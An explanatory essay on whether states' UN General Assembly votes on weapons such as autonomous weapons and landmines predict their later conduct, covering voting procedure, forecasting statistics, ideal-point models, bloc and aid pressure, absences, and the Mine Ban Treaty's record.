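# Do UN votes on emerging technology predict what states deploy?

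## What is a UN vote on a weapon, and what would it mean for it to predict conduct?

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. Every autumn they vote on several dozen resolutions about weapons such as landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear arms and, since 2023, autonomous weapon systems, which select and strike targets without further human action once activated (states dispute the exact definition). The resolutions are non-binding recommendations, but the governments that vote on them also fight wars, buy arms and fund weapons programmes, so an outsider can compare each government's votes with its later conduct. This comparison is useful now because governments are signing declarations on the safety of artificial intelligence. Those declarations have almost no track record, while votes on older weapons can be compared with decades of conduct.

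### From draft to resolution

A draft resolution on weapons starts in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, where every member state has a seat. According to the United Nations guide *Action Phase*, the sponsor introduces the text, delegations may comment, and the committee then adopts it by consensus or by a vote. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, the full Assembly normally waits for the committee's report before making a final decision. States therefore act on the same text twice, first in October or November and again some weeks later, and the two tallies often differ.

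The 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons shows how.

| | Yes | No | Abstain | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 9 |

The number of yes votes rose by five in the four weeks between the committee and Assembly votes, but no state switched to yes from a no or an abstention. Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini, Grenada and Seychelles had not voted in committee and voted yes in December. Nicaragua went from not voting to abstaining. Fiji was the only state to change a vote it had cast, from yes to abstention. These votes are listed in the United Nations report on the committee's session and in the Assembly's voting record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

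Attendance will not always explain the difference between committee and Assembly totals. For the 2025 landmine resolution, Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives 154-1-23 in committee and 159-1-19 in the Assembly. Only one more state took part the second time, yet yes votes rose by five and abstentions fell by four, so some states probably changed their votes. Totals cannot confirm this, so a study of votes needs to know how each state voted, preferably in the Assembly, where the vote is the formal decision and in 2024 had fewer gaps.

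The rules count only members that vote yes or no as "present and voting", so abstentions are left out of the count that decides whether a text passes. In 2024 the committee adopted a text on assuring non-nuclear states against nuclear attack by 117 to none, with 64 abstentions, a third of the UN's membership. An abstaining government's view can be anything from mild sympathy to opposition it would rather not make public. Absence is even harder to interpret. Nine states, including Afghanistan and Venezuela, have a blank beside their names in the December 2024 record, which can mean that the delegation wasn't in the room, that its voting right was suspended over unpaid dues, or that it wanted to avoid the question. Some votes are also recorded by mistake. In the same committee session, Kuwait is listed as abstaining on a paragraph about improvised explosive devices, but its delegation said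 afterwards that it had meant to vote yes.

Any representative may also ask the committee to vote on parts of a text before it votes on the whole. If nobody objects, or a majority overrules the objection, the committee votes on the parts one at a time. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the reports of the First Committee* (2024) records nineteen such votes on the 2024 autonomous weapons draft. The least popular passage, with 131 votes in favour, 4 against and 20 abstentions, only specified that some informal consultations would last two days and take place in New York. Canada, South Korea, Singapore and South Africa abstained on the related paragraph that set up those consultations, then voted for the whole resolution. Poland voted against the paragraph and abstained on the whole, while North Korea abstained on the paragraph and voted against the whole. A vote on a complete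 text therefore combines a government's view of the weapon with its view of who should discuss the weapon and where.

A government can say which parts of a resolution it objects to in an explanation of vote, a short statement made before or after the ballot. In the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the delegate listed the ten paragraphs Russia had opposed and said it had abstained on every other paragraph put to a separate vote. Such statements are the best evidence of which parts of a text a state objects to, but governments also use them to argue for their positions.

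Many texts never reach a vote. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by consensus, which the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* defines as adoption without a vote. This differs from unanimity, because members may let a text through while disliking parts of it. Researchers then have no list of how each state voted. For a 2022 resolution on debating Security Council vetoes, the voting record, the UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022), notes that the Assembly adopted it without a vote and lists no states. Sometimes separate votes on parts of a text still record disagreement. In 2024 the First Committee voted separately on twelve paragraphs of a text on women and disarmament, with up to 27 abstentions, and then adopted the whole text by consensus.

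The UN records how each state voted only when a state requests it. The United States, Iran and Russia requested the votes on the 2025 autonomous weapons text. That year the committee held recorded votes on 49 of its 63 texts, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Most texts therefore have a voting record, but some that matter here do not. The resolutions on the UN's working group on cyber security passed without a vote in both 2024 and 2025, so there is no state-by-state record to compare with each state's hacking. Even when a resolution passes without a vote for years, states may not all agree with it. States adopted the annual resolution on the illicit trade in small arms without a vote from 2022 to 2025. In October 2026 the committee approved it by 178 to 1 with no abstentions, and the United States cast the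 only vote against, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). We can't tell from the earlier records whether the United States changed its position or had the same objection for years without voicing it.

A state that objects alone is outvoted in the Assembly, but it can block or weaken a decision in a forum that requires consensus. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place in such a forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Russian opposition weakened the outcome there in November 2026, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This is partly why supporters of a treaty take their drafts to New York and why opponents object to that venue.

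### The ladder of commitment

A vote is one of several ways a government can take a position, and the consequences of going back on that position depend on how the government took it.

A speech commits a state least, because the delegate speaks for the government of the day and the next delegate can say something else. A group of 70 states went a little further on autonomous weapons in 2022 by putting their names to a joint statement. A vote on a resolution is public, dated and attached to an agreed text, but it creates no legal duty, and the text may ask for very little. In the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN General Assembly "decided" only to hold two days of consultations and to put the subject on the next year's agenda. In the rest of the text, it affirms, welcomes, invites or calls upon. The resolution did not require any of the 166 governments that voted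 for it to change a weapons programme. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, blames a few heavily armed states for cutting the draft down before the vote.

A political declaration also has no legal force, but a state has to opt in by name, often to a promise about its own behaviour. Under the law of treaties, a state that signs a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose, although the treaty's rules do not bind it yet. A state becomes a state party by ratifying the treaty, or by acceding to it if it never signed, and the rules then bind it once the treaty is in force.

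Fewer states usually take part as the commitment gets stronger, from voting for a resolution to joining a treaty. In December 2025, 119 states voted for the Assembly's resolution in support of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. As of that October, 95 states had signed the treaty and 74 had become parties, so at least 21 signatories had not ratified it. This ranking of commitments is only approximate, since a precise declaration can constrain a government more than a vague treaty. States can also leave a treaty after joining it. The Assembly adopted its 2025 landmine resolution amid reports that several countries intended to leave the Mine Ban Convention.

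### Conduct that can be compared with a vote

That convention's full title names five kinds of conduct. The convention prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines and provides for their destruction. Withdrawal from a treaty is a sixth kind.

Some of these are much easier to observe than others. Use leaves victims and fragments, though the user often denies it. Transfers may show up in trade records or on a battlefield. Production and stockpiles are usually secret, and even intrusive inspection can leave doubt about them. Chemical weapons are the best-inspected case. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* reports that, as of 2024, inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 chemical weapons production facilities in Syria, but the head of the inspecting organisation still could not treat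 Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. Destruction can also run years late, as it did in Libya, Russia and the United States, which missed an extended deadline of April 2012. Withdrawal from a treaty is public and dated, but a state can withdraw and never use the weapon.

Different measures of conduct can give different results for the same country. A government may stop laying mines but keep a stockpile and continue exporting them. Anyone testing whether votes predict conduct therefore has to choose the measure and the period before looking at the results. Otherwise, they could choose ones that support almost any conclusion.

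### What "predict" means

One possible measure of conduct is whether a state uses the weapon in the five years after a vote. By this measure, a state that doesn't use it is restrained. Every voting state then falls into one of four groups, based on how it voted and whether it was restrained.

| | Later restrained | Later used the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | a | b |
| Abstained or voted no | c | d |

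Three quantities follow from the table:

- Hit rate = a / (a + c), the share of restrained states that had voted yes.
- False-alarm rate = b / (b + d), the share of users that had voted yes.
- Likelihood ratio of a yes vote = hit rate / false-alarm rate.

The likelihood ratio measures how far a yes vote should move a forecaster. A ratio of 1 means that users and non-users vote yes equally often, so the vote carries no information. A ratio of 5 multiplies the odds of restraint by five. The odds it multiplies come from the base rate, which is how often states in the group show restraint before anyone knows how a particular one voted:

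odds of restraint after seeing the vote = odds before × likelihood ratio

The main difficulty here is the low base rate, since few states ever use any given weapon. In an invented example, 150 of 180 states vote yes on a ban and 30 abstain or vote no. Over the next five years, 148 of the yes-voters do not use the weapon (a) and 2 do (b), while 26 of the other states do not use it (c) and 4 do (d).

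A forecaster who ignores the votes and predicts that no state will use the weapon is right about 174 of 180 states, or 97%. One who predicts restraint from every yes-voter and use from every other state is right about only 152, or 84%. A yes vote is still some evidence of restraint. Of the 174 states that refrained, 148 voted yes (a hit rate of 0.85), as did 2 of the 6 that used the weapon (a false-alarm rate of 0.33), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. But the base rate of restraint is already 97%, so a yes vote raises the probability only about two points, to just under 99%.

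Most of those 180 states were never going to use the weapon, because they do not own it, could not easily make it, or have no war in which it would help. The states worth forecasting are those that have the weapon or can make it, and that face a conflict in which it would be useful. Suppose this at-risk group has 20 states, including all six users, and that eight of the 20 voted yes.

| | States | Users | Restrained, all | Restrained, yes-voters | Restrained, others | Likelihood ratio |
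|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voting states | 180 | 6 | 97% | 99% (148 of 150) | 87% (26 of 30) | 2.6 |
| At-risk group | 20 | 6 | 70% | 75% (6 of 8) | 67% (8 of 12) | 1.3 |

The ratio has fallen by half, although no state's vote or conduct has changed. The larger figure came from including 160 harmless states, 142 of which had voted yes. They made a yes vote look like a sign of restraint, when it was mainly a sign of having no use for the weapon. Among the states whose conduct was in doubt, a yes vote raised the forecast from 70% to 75%. Real at-risk groups could show a stronger link than this invented one, but a test on all UN members can't show whether they do.

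Small groups also make the result weak, because one government's decision can change it a lot. If one of the two yes-voting users had not used the weapon, the at-risk ratio would have been 2.3 instead of 1.3. Every real case has this weakness to some degree.

Deciding which states belong in the group takes judgement, and it has to be done before looking at who used the weapon, because a group chosen with hindsight will show whatever pattern was used to choose it. For autonomous weapons, membership of the group does not follow the vote. Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists the states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained, and reports that many of them have been investing heavily in military AI and related technologies. But Stop Killer Robots names the weapons programmes of both Russia, which voted no, and the United States, which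 voted yes that year.

Anyone filling in the table must also decide how to count abstainers. Grouping them with the no votes loses information, but it is often necessary because there are too few no votes to estimate a rate. On the day of the 2024 autonomous weapons vote, the committee also approved the landmine text with 15 abstentions and the cluster munition text with 38, and Russia cast the only vote against each, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*. Where the numbers allow, abstentions should have their own row and likelihood ratio. States that did not vote should be left out, since their positions would have to be guessed.

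### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that UN votes "matter", or that they are "just words", may have any of three claims in mind.

One claim is that votes predict conduct, meaning that knowing how a state voted improves a forecast of what it will do. The two-by-two table tests only this claim, which can hold whatever the reason for the link. If the states that vote for a ban are the ones whose generals had already lost interest in the weapon, the vote is still useful to a forecaster.

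Another is that votes cause conduct. A government that votes yes might then hold back because of its vote, for example because it fears embarrassment or because its officials begin to treat the text as policy. Showing this would require knowing what the same government would have done without the vote, which nobody observes. The main obstacle is the selection effect: states tend to join commitments they would have kept anyway, so even a perfect likelihood ratio is compatible with no causal effect. A resolution could also change conduct a great deal while individual votes predicted almost nothing, if it gradually stigmatised a weapon for all states, including those that abstained.

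The remaining claim is that a vote expresses a sincere wish for a rule that binds everyone. People who accuse states of hypocrisy tend to overlook this. A government can sincerely prefer a world in which no state has a weapon to one in which every state has it, and still refuse to be the only one without it. Such a government can vote yes and keep building the weapon without contradicting itself. Its vote is a poor guide to what it will do alone, but may show what it would sign if its rivals signed too. A no vote can also mislead, since a state with no plans for the weapon may object to the forum or to a single paragraph of the resolution. A table of votes and conduct cannot show whether a state sincerely wants a rule that binds everyone. Better evidence is found in its explanations of vote, how it behaves during negotiations, and whether it ratifies once its rivals do.

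## Why do states vote as they do, and what do their votes measure?

A government may vote yes because it wants a rule, because its allies are voting yes, because a donor is watching how it votes, or by mistake. The voting record looks the same in each case. Political scientists have used these records for decades, mostly to measure how closely governments align with one another. *Your Silence Speaks Volumes* (Coggins and Morse 2022) puts the number of published articles that build such measures from UN votes at more than 100. The measures are useful to forecasters, but they reflect something much broader than a government's view of any one weapon.

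### From roll calls to a position on a scale

The simplest measure counts agreement. Score a no as −1, an abstention as 0 and a yes as 1, and compare two states on the N resolutions where both voted:

agreement = 1 − (sum of squared differences) / 4N

Two states score 1 if they always vote alike and 0 if they always vote on opposite sides. A yes paired with an abstention counts as 0.75.

This score depends heavily on what the Assembly votes on. If the number of resolutions on a subject that divides the United States and France doubles from one year to the next, their score falls even if neither government has changed its position. The score also makes any two states that vote yes on nearly everything look like close allies.

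Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, dealt with this by estimating the positions of states separately from the properties of the resolutions. Their estimates run from 1946 to 2012. Each state has one number per year, θ, called its ideal point, which has to be inferred from its votes. Each resolution has three numbers: β, which measures how strongly support for the text depends on θ, and two cut-points, c₁ and c₂, which separate no from abstention and abstention from yes. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, adapts the model to votes through 2025 and writes a state's support for a resolution as

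support = β × θ + ε

where ε is a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The state votes no if its support is below c₁, abstains if it is between c₁ and c₂, and votes yes if it is above c₂. If Φ(x) is the probability that such an error is below x, then:

- P(no) = Φ(c₁ − βθ)
- P(abstain) = Φ(c₂ − βθ) − Φ(c₁ − βθ)
- P(yes) = 1 − Φ(c₂ − βθ)

Take an invented resolution that states close to Washington tend to dislike, with β = −1, c₁ = −2 and c₂ = −1.

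| Ideal point θ | Yes | Abstain | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| 2.5 | 7% | 24% | 69% |

If β were 0, every state would have the same chance of voting yes (84%), abstaining (14%) or voting no (2%), and researchers could learn nothing about a state's ideal point from its vote on the text. In practice researchers know only the votes, so they estimate the ideal points, β values and cut-points that together best fit the whole record. They treat absences as missing data.

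A state's votes can change from one year to the next because the state has moved or because the resolutions have changed. Researchers can separate the two more easily because the Assembly votes on many of the same texts every year. If a resolution's wording hasn't changed, they can hold its β and cut-points fixed, so that a lasting change in a state's votes on it counts as movement by the state. They can then use the repeated texts to place new ones on the same scale. Chupilkin matched 1,360 of 5,555 resolutions to repeated items. The model also assumes that a state's ideal point this year is probably close to last year's, which reduces noise but can blur a sudden change of policy.

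Bailey and colleagues interpret the resulting scale as a measure of a state's position toward the US-led liberal order. In Chupilkin's estimates for 2001–2025, the United States is more than two standard deviations above average, Russia is close to average, and Britain and France are in between.

The choice of measure can change the answer. Chupilkin also gave the text of all 5,555 resolutions to four AI language models and asked each to vote on the substance alone, without representing any country. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, GPT-5 was closest to China by raw agreement since 2001 but closest to Russia by ideal point. GPT-5 and China had a high agreement score because they supported most of the texts, 97% and 85% respectively. The ideal-point model gives more weight to the resolutions that divide states. Bailey and colleagues found that conclusions about whether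 democracies avoid fighting one another also depend on the measure.

### Why alignment is a poor guide to one weapon

An ideal point summarises votes on Palestine, development, human rights and many other issues. A state's interest in a particular weapon may have little to do with any of these, and some weapons votes do not fit the scale at all.

On 29 October 2026 the United States and Russia cast the only two votes against the First Committee's resolution on the landmine convention, which passed with 158 in favour and 20 abstentions, according to 日本時事新聞. Under the model, the probability of a no vote can only rise or only fall as a country's position on the scale, θ, increases. If their positions made both countries likely to vote no, then Britain and France, which lie between them, should have been likely to vote no too. Neither did. The model would have to treat at least one of the two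 no votes as an error. A simpler explanation is that neither the United States nor Russia has joined the convention. The opposition in that day's autonomous weapons vote was similarly mixed. The United States, which had voted yes in 2024, joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus in voting no.

More dimensions might help explain the votes. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, looked for a stable second dimension, and they suggest that work on arms control may need ideal points tailored to the subject. A scale built only from weapons votes would still mix states' views of a weapon with their views of the text's sponsors. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution against an arms race in outer space by 128 to 50, with 8 abstentions. All four of Chupilkin's language models supported it, and its general aims of peaceful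 use and verifiable agreements are easy to endorse. But its preamble also welcomes a draft treaty from China and Russia, and some of the 50 opponents may have been voting against that draft.

Rivalry can affect a state's vote even more than a draft's wording does. In November 2026 India and Israel cast the only votes against a draft on regional arms control, which the committee approved with 180 in favour. The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026) reports that Pakistan and Belarus had put the text forward and that India cited cross-border security concerns. The vote is not enough to infer that India is planning a build-up that the 180 states in favour have ruled out.

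A general score is still useful as a baseline. If a state's ideal point already makes a yes vote 93% likely, a forecaster learns very little from its yes vote. A no vote from the same state would need explaining, and the reason might be related to the weapon.

### Blocs, aid and pressure

Many governments have little at stake in a given resolution and vote with a group, such as the African states or the Group of 77 developing countries. These votes can look like conviction, because the voting record alone does not distinguish loyalty from shared opinion. Heraty and Kilby give the example of Kenya in *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*. Kenya historically did not export cocoa, so voting with West African producers on the cocoa trade would have shown loyalty to the bloc. On decolonisation, Kenya would have voted with its neighbours because it felt as strongly as they did.

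Heraty and Kilby find signs that blocs matter. They used each year's votes to sort states into up to six blocs, then looked at which states asked the UN to correct their votes the following year. States that had voted differently from their bloc were more likely to ask for a correction. But they also cite Hug and Lukács (2013), who studied another UN body and found that states' own preferences mattered more than bloc membership.

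Money is another influence. Since 1983, United States law has required the State Department to identify each year's most important UN votes and the government's aid agency to consider how recipients voted on them. *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2008) examined 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found that those receiving more American aid voted with the United States more often. The link was strongest for budget support and untied grants, which governments can spend most freely. The study found no comparable pattern for the other large Western donors. Carter and Stone (2015) also found evidence of vote-buying. In their study, the United States tended to reward countries that joined it in voting no, and to punish those that didn't join it in voting yes.

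These correlations are hard to interpret because donors also give more to governments that already agree with them. A better test compares important votes with ordinary ones. Dreher and Jensen (2013) found that after a change of leader, countries often moved toward the American position on important votes, but much less on the rest. If the new leaders had simply been more pro-American, both kinds of vote should have shifted. The pattern fits the idea that Washington punishes particular leaders, and that their successors can repair relations by siding with it on important votes.

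China, like the United States, puts pressure on other governments. Heraty and Kilby cite work by Brazys and Dukalskis (2017) on how China induces governments to move toward its position on repeated resolutions. Brazys and Panke (2017) found that poorer, more aid-dependent states were more likely to change position repeatedly on the same resolution. For these states, a changed vote may reflect a new donor or a new leader rather than a change in defence policy.

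How much American pressure distorts a forecast depends on the weapon. The State Department marked 568 of the 5,107 decisions in Heraty and Kilby's 1983–2023 sample as important, about 11%, so most votes are not subject to the strongest pressure. The pressure also falls mainly on small, aid-dependent countries. Few of them could build advanced autonomous weapons, so bought votes would mostly come from the countries that matter least to a forecast of who deploys them. The distortion is worse for landmines, because a poor government fighting an insurgency may both depend on aid and be tempted to lay mines.

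### Missing and corrected votes

A cautious forecaster should leave absent states out of a vote table, but doing so removes some kinds of states more often than others. Coggins and Morse link nearly half of all absences to the UN's own rules. More than 50 countries have lost their vote since 1990 for owing two years' dues. Other absences occur because small missions have too few people. A former member of the American delegation told Kilby that in the 1980s one Pacific island state's delegate was a New York dentist who voted when his appointments allowed. Kilby could not identify the country or the delegate.

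Some governments deliberately miss votes. Coggins and Morse count an absence as strategic if the state voted on something else the same day, since its delegation was evidently able to attend. Their leading example is the March 2014 resolution on Russia's annexation of Crimea, which passed 100 to 11 with 58 abstentions. More than 20 states were absent, including Israel, whose absence pleased Russia and angered the United States. Using roll calls since 1990, they found that a state's ties to the United States helped explain whether it used this tactic.

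Heraty and Kilby analysed about a million votes from 1972 to 2024, excluding those of the United States, Russia and China. Richer countries missed fewer votes, as one would expect if absence mostly reflected a lack of resources. But countries were also less likely to miss final votes on resolutions that divided the great powers, whereas Morse and Coggins's absence study, as published in 2024, found more strategic absences on such votes. Both results could hold, because Heraty and Kilby count every absence and Morse and Coggins count only strategic ones. The direction of the American vote may also matter. States might stay away when the United States wants a yes vote against Russia but attend when it votes no, and pooling the two situations would hide this difference.

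According to both studies, absence and abstention are different choices. In Heraty and Kilby's data, larger economies miss fewer votes but abstain more, and absences also fall and abstentions rise when great powers are split. Recoding absences as abstentions would therefore be a mistake.

A state can also correct the record after a vote by telling the UN how it meant to vote. This never changes the result, even if the vote was close. After one amendment vote ended 74 to 74, South Africa's representative argued that a tie was not a majority, and Gabon's representative then asked to express a vote in favour, according to a United Nations transcript.

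Some corrections plainly fix mistakes. On Christmas Eve 2024 the Assembly took 66 decisions in two and a quarter hours, 38 of them by roll call. The United States voted yes in separate votes on two paragraphs of a text about the effects of nuclear war, and later said it had meant to vote no. To see whether all corrections fix mistakes, Heraty and Kilby used a database by Fjelstul, Hug and Kilby that records original and corrected votes separately. About one vote in 200 was corrected. Three quarters of the corrections came from states that had not voted, and 90% of these were requests to be recorded as voting yes. States voted yes in 79% of the votes they cast and never corrected.

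Heraty and Kilby conclude that the errors or the corrections are not random. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the states that miss the most votes are poorer and may vote yes more often anyway. Their stronger evidence is that states were less likely to correct an absence when the United States had marked the vote as important, which suggests that some had missed it on purpose.

Corrections to votes are too rare to affect a table of all UN members, but a single correction can matter in a group of 20 at-risk states. Older datasets sometimes record the original vote and sometimes the corrected one, so anyone comparing votes with conduct should check which vote theirs records.

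### When a vote costs something

Bought votes, bloc votes and mistakes add noise. A more basic problem is that even a deliberate yes may carry no information, because a government that plans to use a weapon can vote yes as easily as one that doesn't. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (James Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a government can make its intentions believable. It can sink costs by spending money up front, such as on mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by creating a penalty that it will suffer only if it later backs down, such as public anger over a broken promise. Both work because a bluffing government would be less willing to accept the expense or the penalty.

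A yes vote sinks almost nothing. Whether it ties a government's hands depends on how likely others are to notice a breach and how much they would punish it. Suppose that voting yes brings a benefit b in goodwill, that the state pays a penalty k if others catch it using the weapon afterwards, and that the chance of being caught is p. A state that intends to use the weapon still gains from voting yes as long as

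b > p × k

With b = 1, k = 5 and p = 0.1, the expected penalty is 0.5, which is less than b, so a state that intends to use the weapon votes yes. A state that plans restraint also votes yes, because it expects no penalty. If every state faces these numbers, both groups are equally likely to vote yes, and the likelihood ratio is 1. If p rises to 0.4, the expected penalty is 2, which is more than b, so only the states that plan restraint vote yes. On this reasoning, a yes vote should be stronger evidence of planned restraint when a weapon's use is easy to detect than when it is easy to deny.

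Governments often act as if a yes vote has consequences, which weakens the argument's assumption that any state can safely vote yes. According to Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026), the United States tried through diplomacy to have a non-binding climate resolution withdrawn before the Assembly voted on it in May. The UN Digital Library's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026) records the result as 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions and 16 states not voting. Few governments would work to stop a text they could vote for and then ignore. Opponents may worry that repeated resolutions will gradually become law or be quoted against them later. If states with plans for a weapon vote no for this reason, a yes vote is some evidence that a state has no such plans. The strength of that evidence depends on how many states with such plans vote yes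 anyway, which can be learned only from the record of what they do.

Voting no or abstaining on a popular text is harder than voting yes because it isolates the state. Such a vote is therefore good evidence that the state objects to something, though not necessarily to limits on the weapon.

The 2026 small arms resolution is a useful test because the United States alone opposed a text it had previously let pass. The resolution, sponsored by Japan, Colombia and South Africa, calls on states to carry out a 2001 UN programme against the illicit trade in guns and schedules expert meetings on newer problems such as 3D-printed firearms.

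A change of government in Washington doesn't explain the vote, because the current administration took office in January 2025, let the previous year's resolution pass by consensus that December, and opposed the text the next time. Its policy on UN texts may have hardened in between, or it may have objected to something in the new draft. According to 日本時事新聞, the UN's meeting record contains no American explanation for the vote.

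That afternoon, the United States opposed six texts on conventional weapons, four of them alone, including one on improvised explosive devices and one on the Arms Trade Treaty. But it let a resolution on helping states curb illicit small arms pass without a vote, so it probably does not oppose action against gun trafficking as such. Its opposition is better evidence of an objection to how the UN handles the subject, and is too weak a basis for predicting a change in American arms transfers.

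Votes on other subjects show the same pattern. In July 2026 the United States and Israel were the only states to vote against a declaration on urban development, which 148 states supported. Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026) reports that the American delegate objected to passages on sanctions, development finance, climate change and gender. Even ceremonial texts have drawn a single vote against. A list of votes from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2026) shows International Coffee Day passing by 150 to 1 and International Wellness Day by 143 to 1, though it gives only Switzerland's position.

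A government that has already accepted isolation many times is probably less deterred by it, so each further no vote is weaker evidence of its plans. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government votes no on 90% of weapons texts when it plans to use the weapon and on 80% when it doesn't. Its no vote multiplies the odds that it plans to use the weapon by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If another government votes no on 40% of texts when it has such plans and 5% when it doesn't, its no vote multiplies those odds by eight.

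Sponsorship may give an earlier sign of a state's position, because a government has to add its name to a draft. *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data* (Mesquita, Martins and Seabra, 2022) uses these choices in place of roll calls, since they exist even when a text passes by consensus. The small arms resolution had 87 sponsors in 2022, 86 in 2023, 83 in 2024 and 78 in 2025, then 76 in the year the United States voted no. Support was falling while the official record still showed agreement, although a state may stop sponsoring a text for mundane reasons, such as a missed deadline.

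## Did states that voted for the landmine ban stop using landmines?

Most states that vote for the landmine ban do not lay landmines, but most of them have no war in which they would want to. States with access to mines and a hostile neighbor are a harder test. Ukraine voted yes and has laid mines, and five other European states that voted yes have left the treaty so they can have mines again.

The Mine Ban Convention, usually called the Mine Ban Treaty, outlaws antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them, touches them or comes close. It does not outlaw the larger mines designed to destroy vehicles.

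### Thirty years of votes

In 1996 the United States became the first country to introduce a General Assembly resolution for a ban, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the UNGA Mine Ban Treaty Resolution*, a guide from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The United States never joined the treaty that followed. Other governments negotiated it outside the UN and agreed on the text in September 1997, and the first 122 governments signed it that December. The treaty came into force in March 1999. It requires each state party to destroy its landmine stocks within four years and clear its mined land within ten.

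Every year since 1997 the Assembly has also voted on a resolution that urges all states to join the treaty and carry it out. ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's annual survey of mine policy and use, gives the results through 2024, and Reaching Critical Will gives the 2025 result.

| Assembly vote | Yes | No | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 142 | 0 | 18 |
| 2001 | 138 | 0 | 19 |
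| 2013 | 165 | 0 | 19 |
| 2022 | 167 | 0 | 17 |
| 2023 | 170 | 1 | 16 |
| 2024 | 173 | 1 | 14 |
| 2025 | 159 | 1 | 19 |

Support peaked in 2024 and then fell by 14 votes, to its lowest level since 2005. Abstentions rose by five, while nine fewer states took part, so more of the fall appears as absence than as open disagreement. The committee votes suggest that the decline has not continued, since 158 states voted in favour in October 2026, four more than a year earlier.

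The opposition has been very stable. ICBL names 13 states outside the treaty that have consistently abstained since the first vote: the United States, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt, Syria, Cuba, Vietnam, Uzbekistan and the two Koreas. In 2024, 12 of them abstained again, along with Nepal and Saudi Arabia, and Russia cast the only no vote.

That year, six of the abstainers (Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea) said they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but could not join because of their security needs. Egypt and Iran also objected that the treaty's negotiators had worked outside the UN.

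### Voting yes from outside the treaty

Only 160 UN members were parties when the Assembly voted in December 2024, so at least 13 of the 173 yes votes came from states that the treaty did not bind. China, the most important of these, used to abstain or stay away, but by 2013 it was regularly voting yes. It still has a stockpile of mines, which earlier editions of *Landmine Monitor* estimated at about five million. ICBL lists 12 non-parties that produce antipersonnel mines or have not ruled out producing them. The list includes China and two other regular yes-voters, Armenia and Singapore, although ICBL has no evidence that any of the three is making mines now.

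Singapore voted for a resolution that urges every state to join a blanket ban on antipersonnel mines. Its delegate said in 2024 that Singapore supports all initiatives against the indiscriminate use of these mines, but that states have a right to acquire arms for self-defence and a blanket ban may be counterproductive. A forecaster who read only the voting record would think Singapore much closer to joining the ban than one who read this explanation.

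A yes vote from outside the treaty is sometimes a step towards joining. ICBL's guide, which covers votes up to 2013, names 15 non-parties that either had always voted yes or had come round to doing so. Three of them have joined since: Sri Lanka, the Marshall Islands and Tonga. The guide also names 15 non-parties that were then abstaining, and only Lebanon has joined from that group. Lebanon was an unusual abstainer. According to the guide, it voted yes at first, voted against the resolution in 1999 and then abstained every year, but by 2024 it was no longer among the abstainers. (ICBL's later table shows no vote against in 1999, so the two documents disagree about that year.)

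Three out of 15 is more than one out of 15, but the difference is only two states. The three yes-voters that joined also gave up little. Two are Pacific island states with no land borders, and Sri Lanka joined in 2017, eight years after its civil war ended. China, Armenia and the other yes-voters that had a large stock of mines or a hostile neighbour have not joined.

### What governments did with their mines

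*Landmine Monitor* is the best public record of what states do with landmines, but its researchers don't carry out inspections. They gather published information and sometimes make field visits, and they do not report from war zones. They also belong to a campaign for the treaty. A state with no recorded use may still have laid mines that nobody documented.

The 2026 edition recorded new use by the armed forces of five countries: Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) summarises its findings. The evidence is not equally good for all five:

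- Russia has laid at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022. ICBL calls this the most widespread use in decades. Factory markings date some of the mines to 2021, so Russia was still producing them shortly before the invasion.
- Myanmar's army has used mines in every year since the survey began in 1999, and more heavily in the two years before the 2025 edition.
- For Iran and North Korea, the 2025 edition relied on reports of mines laid along their own borders. In North Korea's case, these came from the media and from the authorities in South Korea, its main adversary.
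- Ukraine's own soldiers have posted photographs and videos that indicate use, but the scale is unclear.

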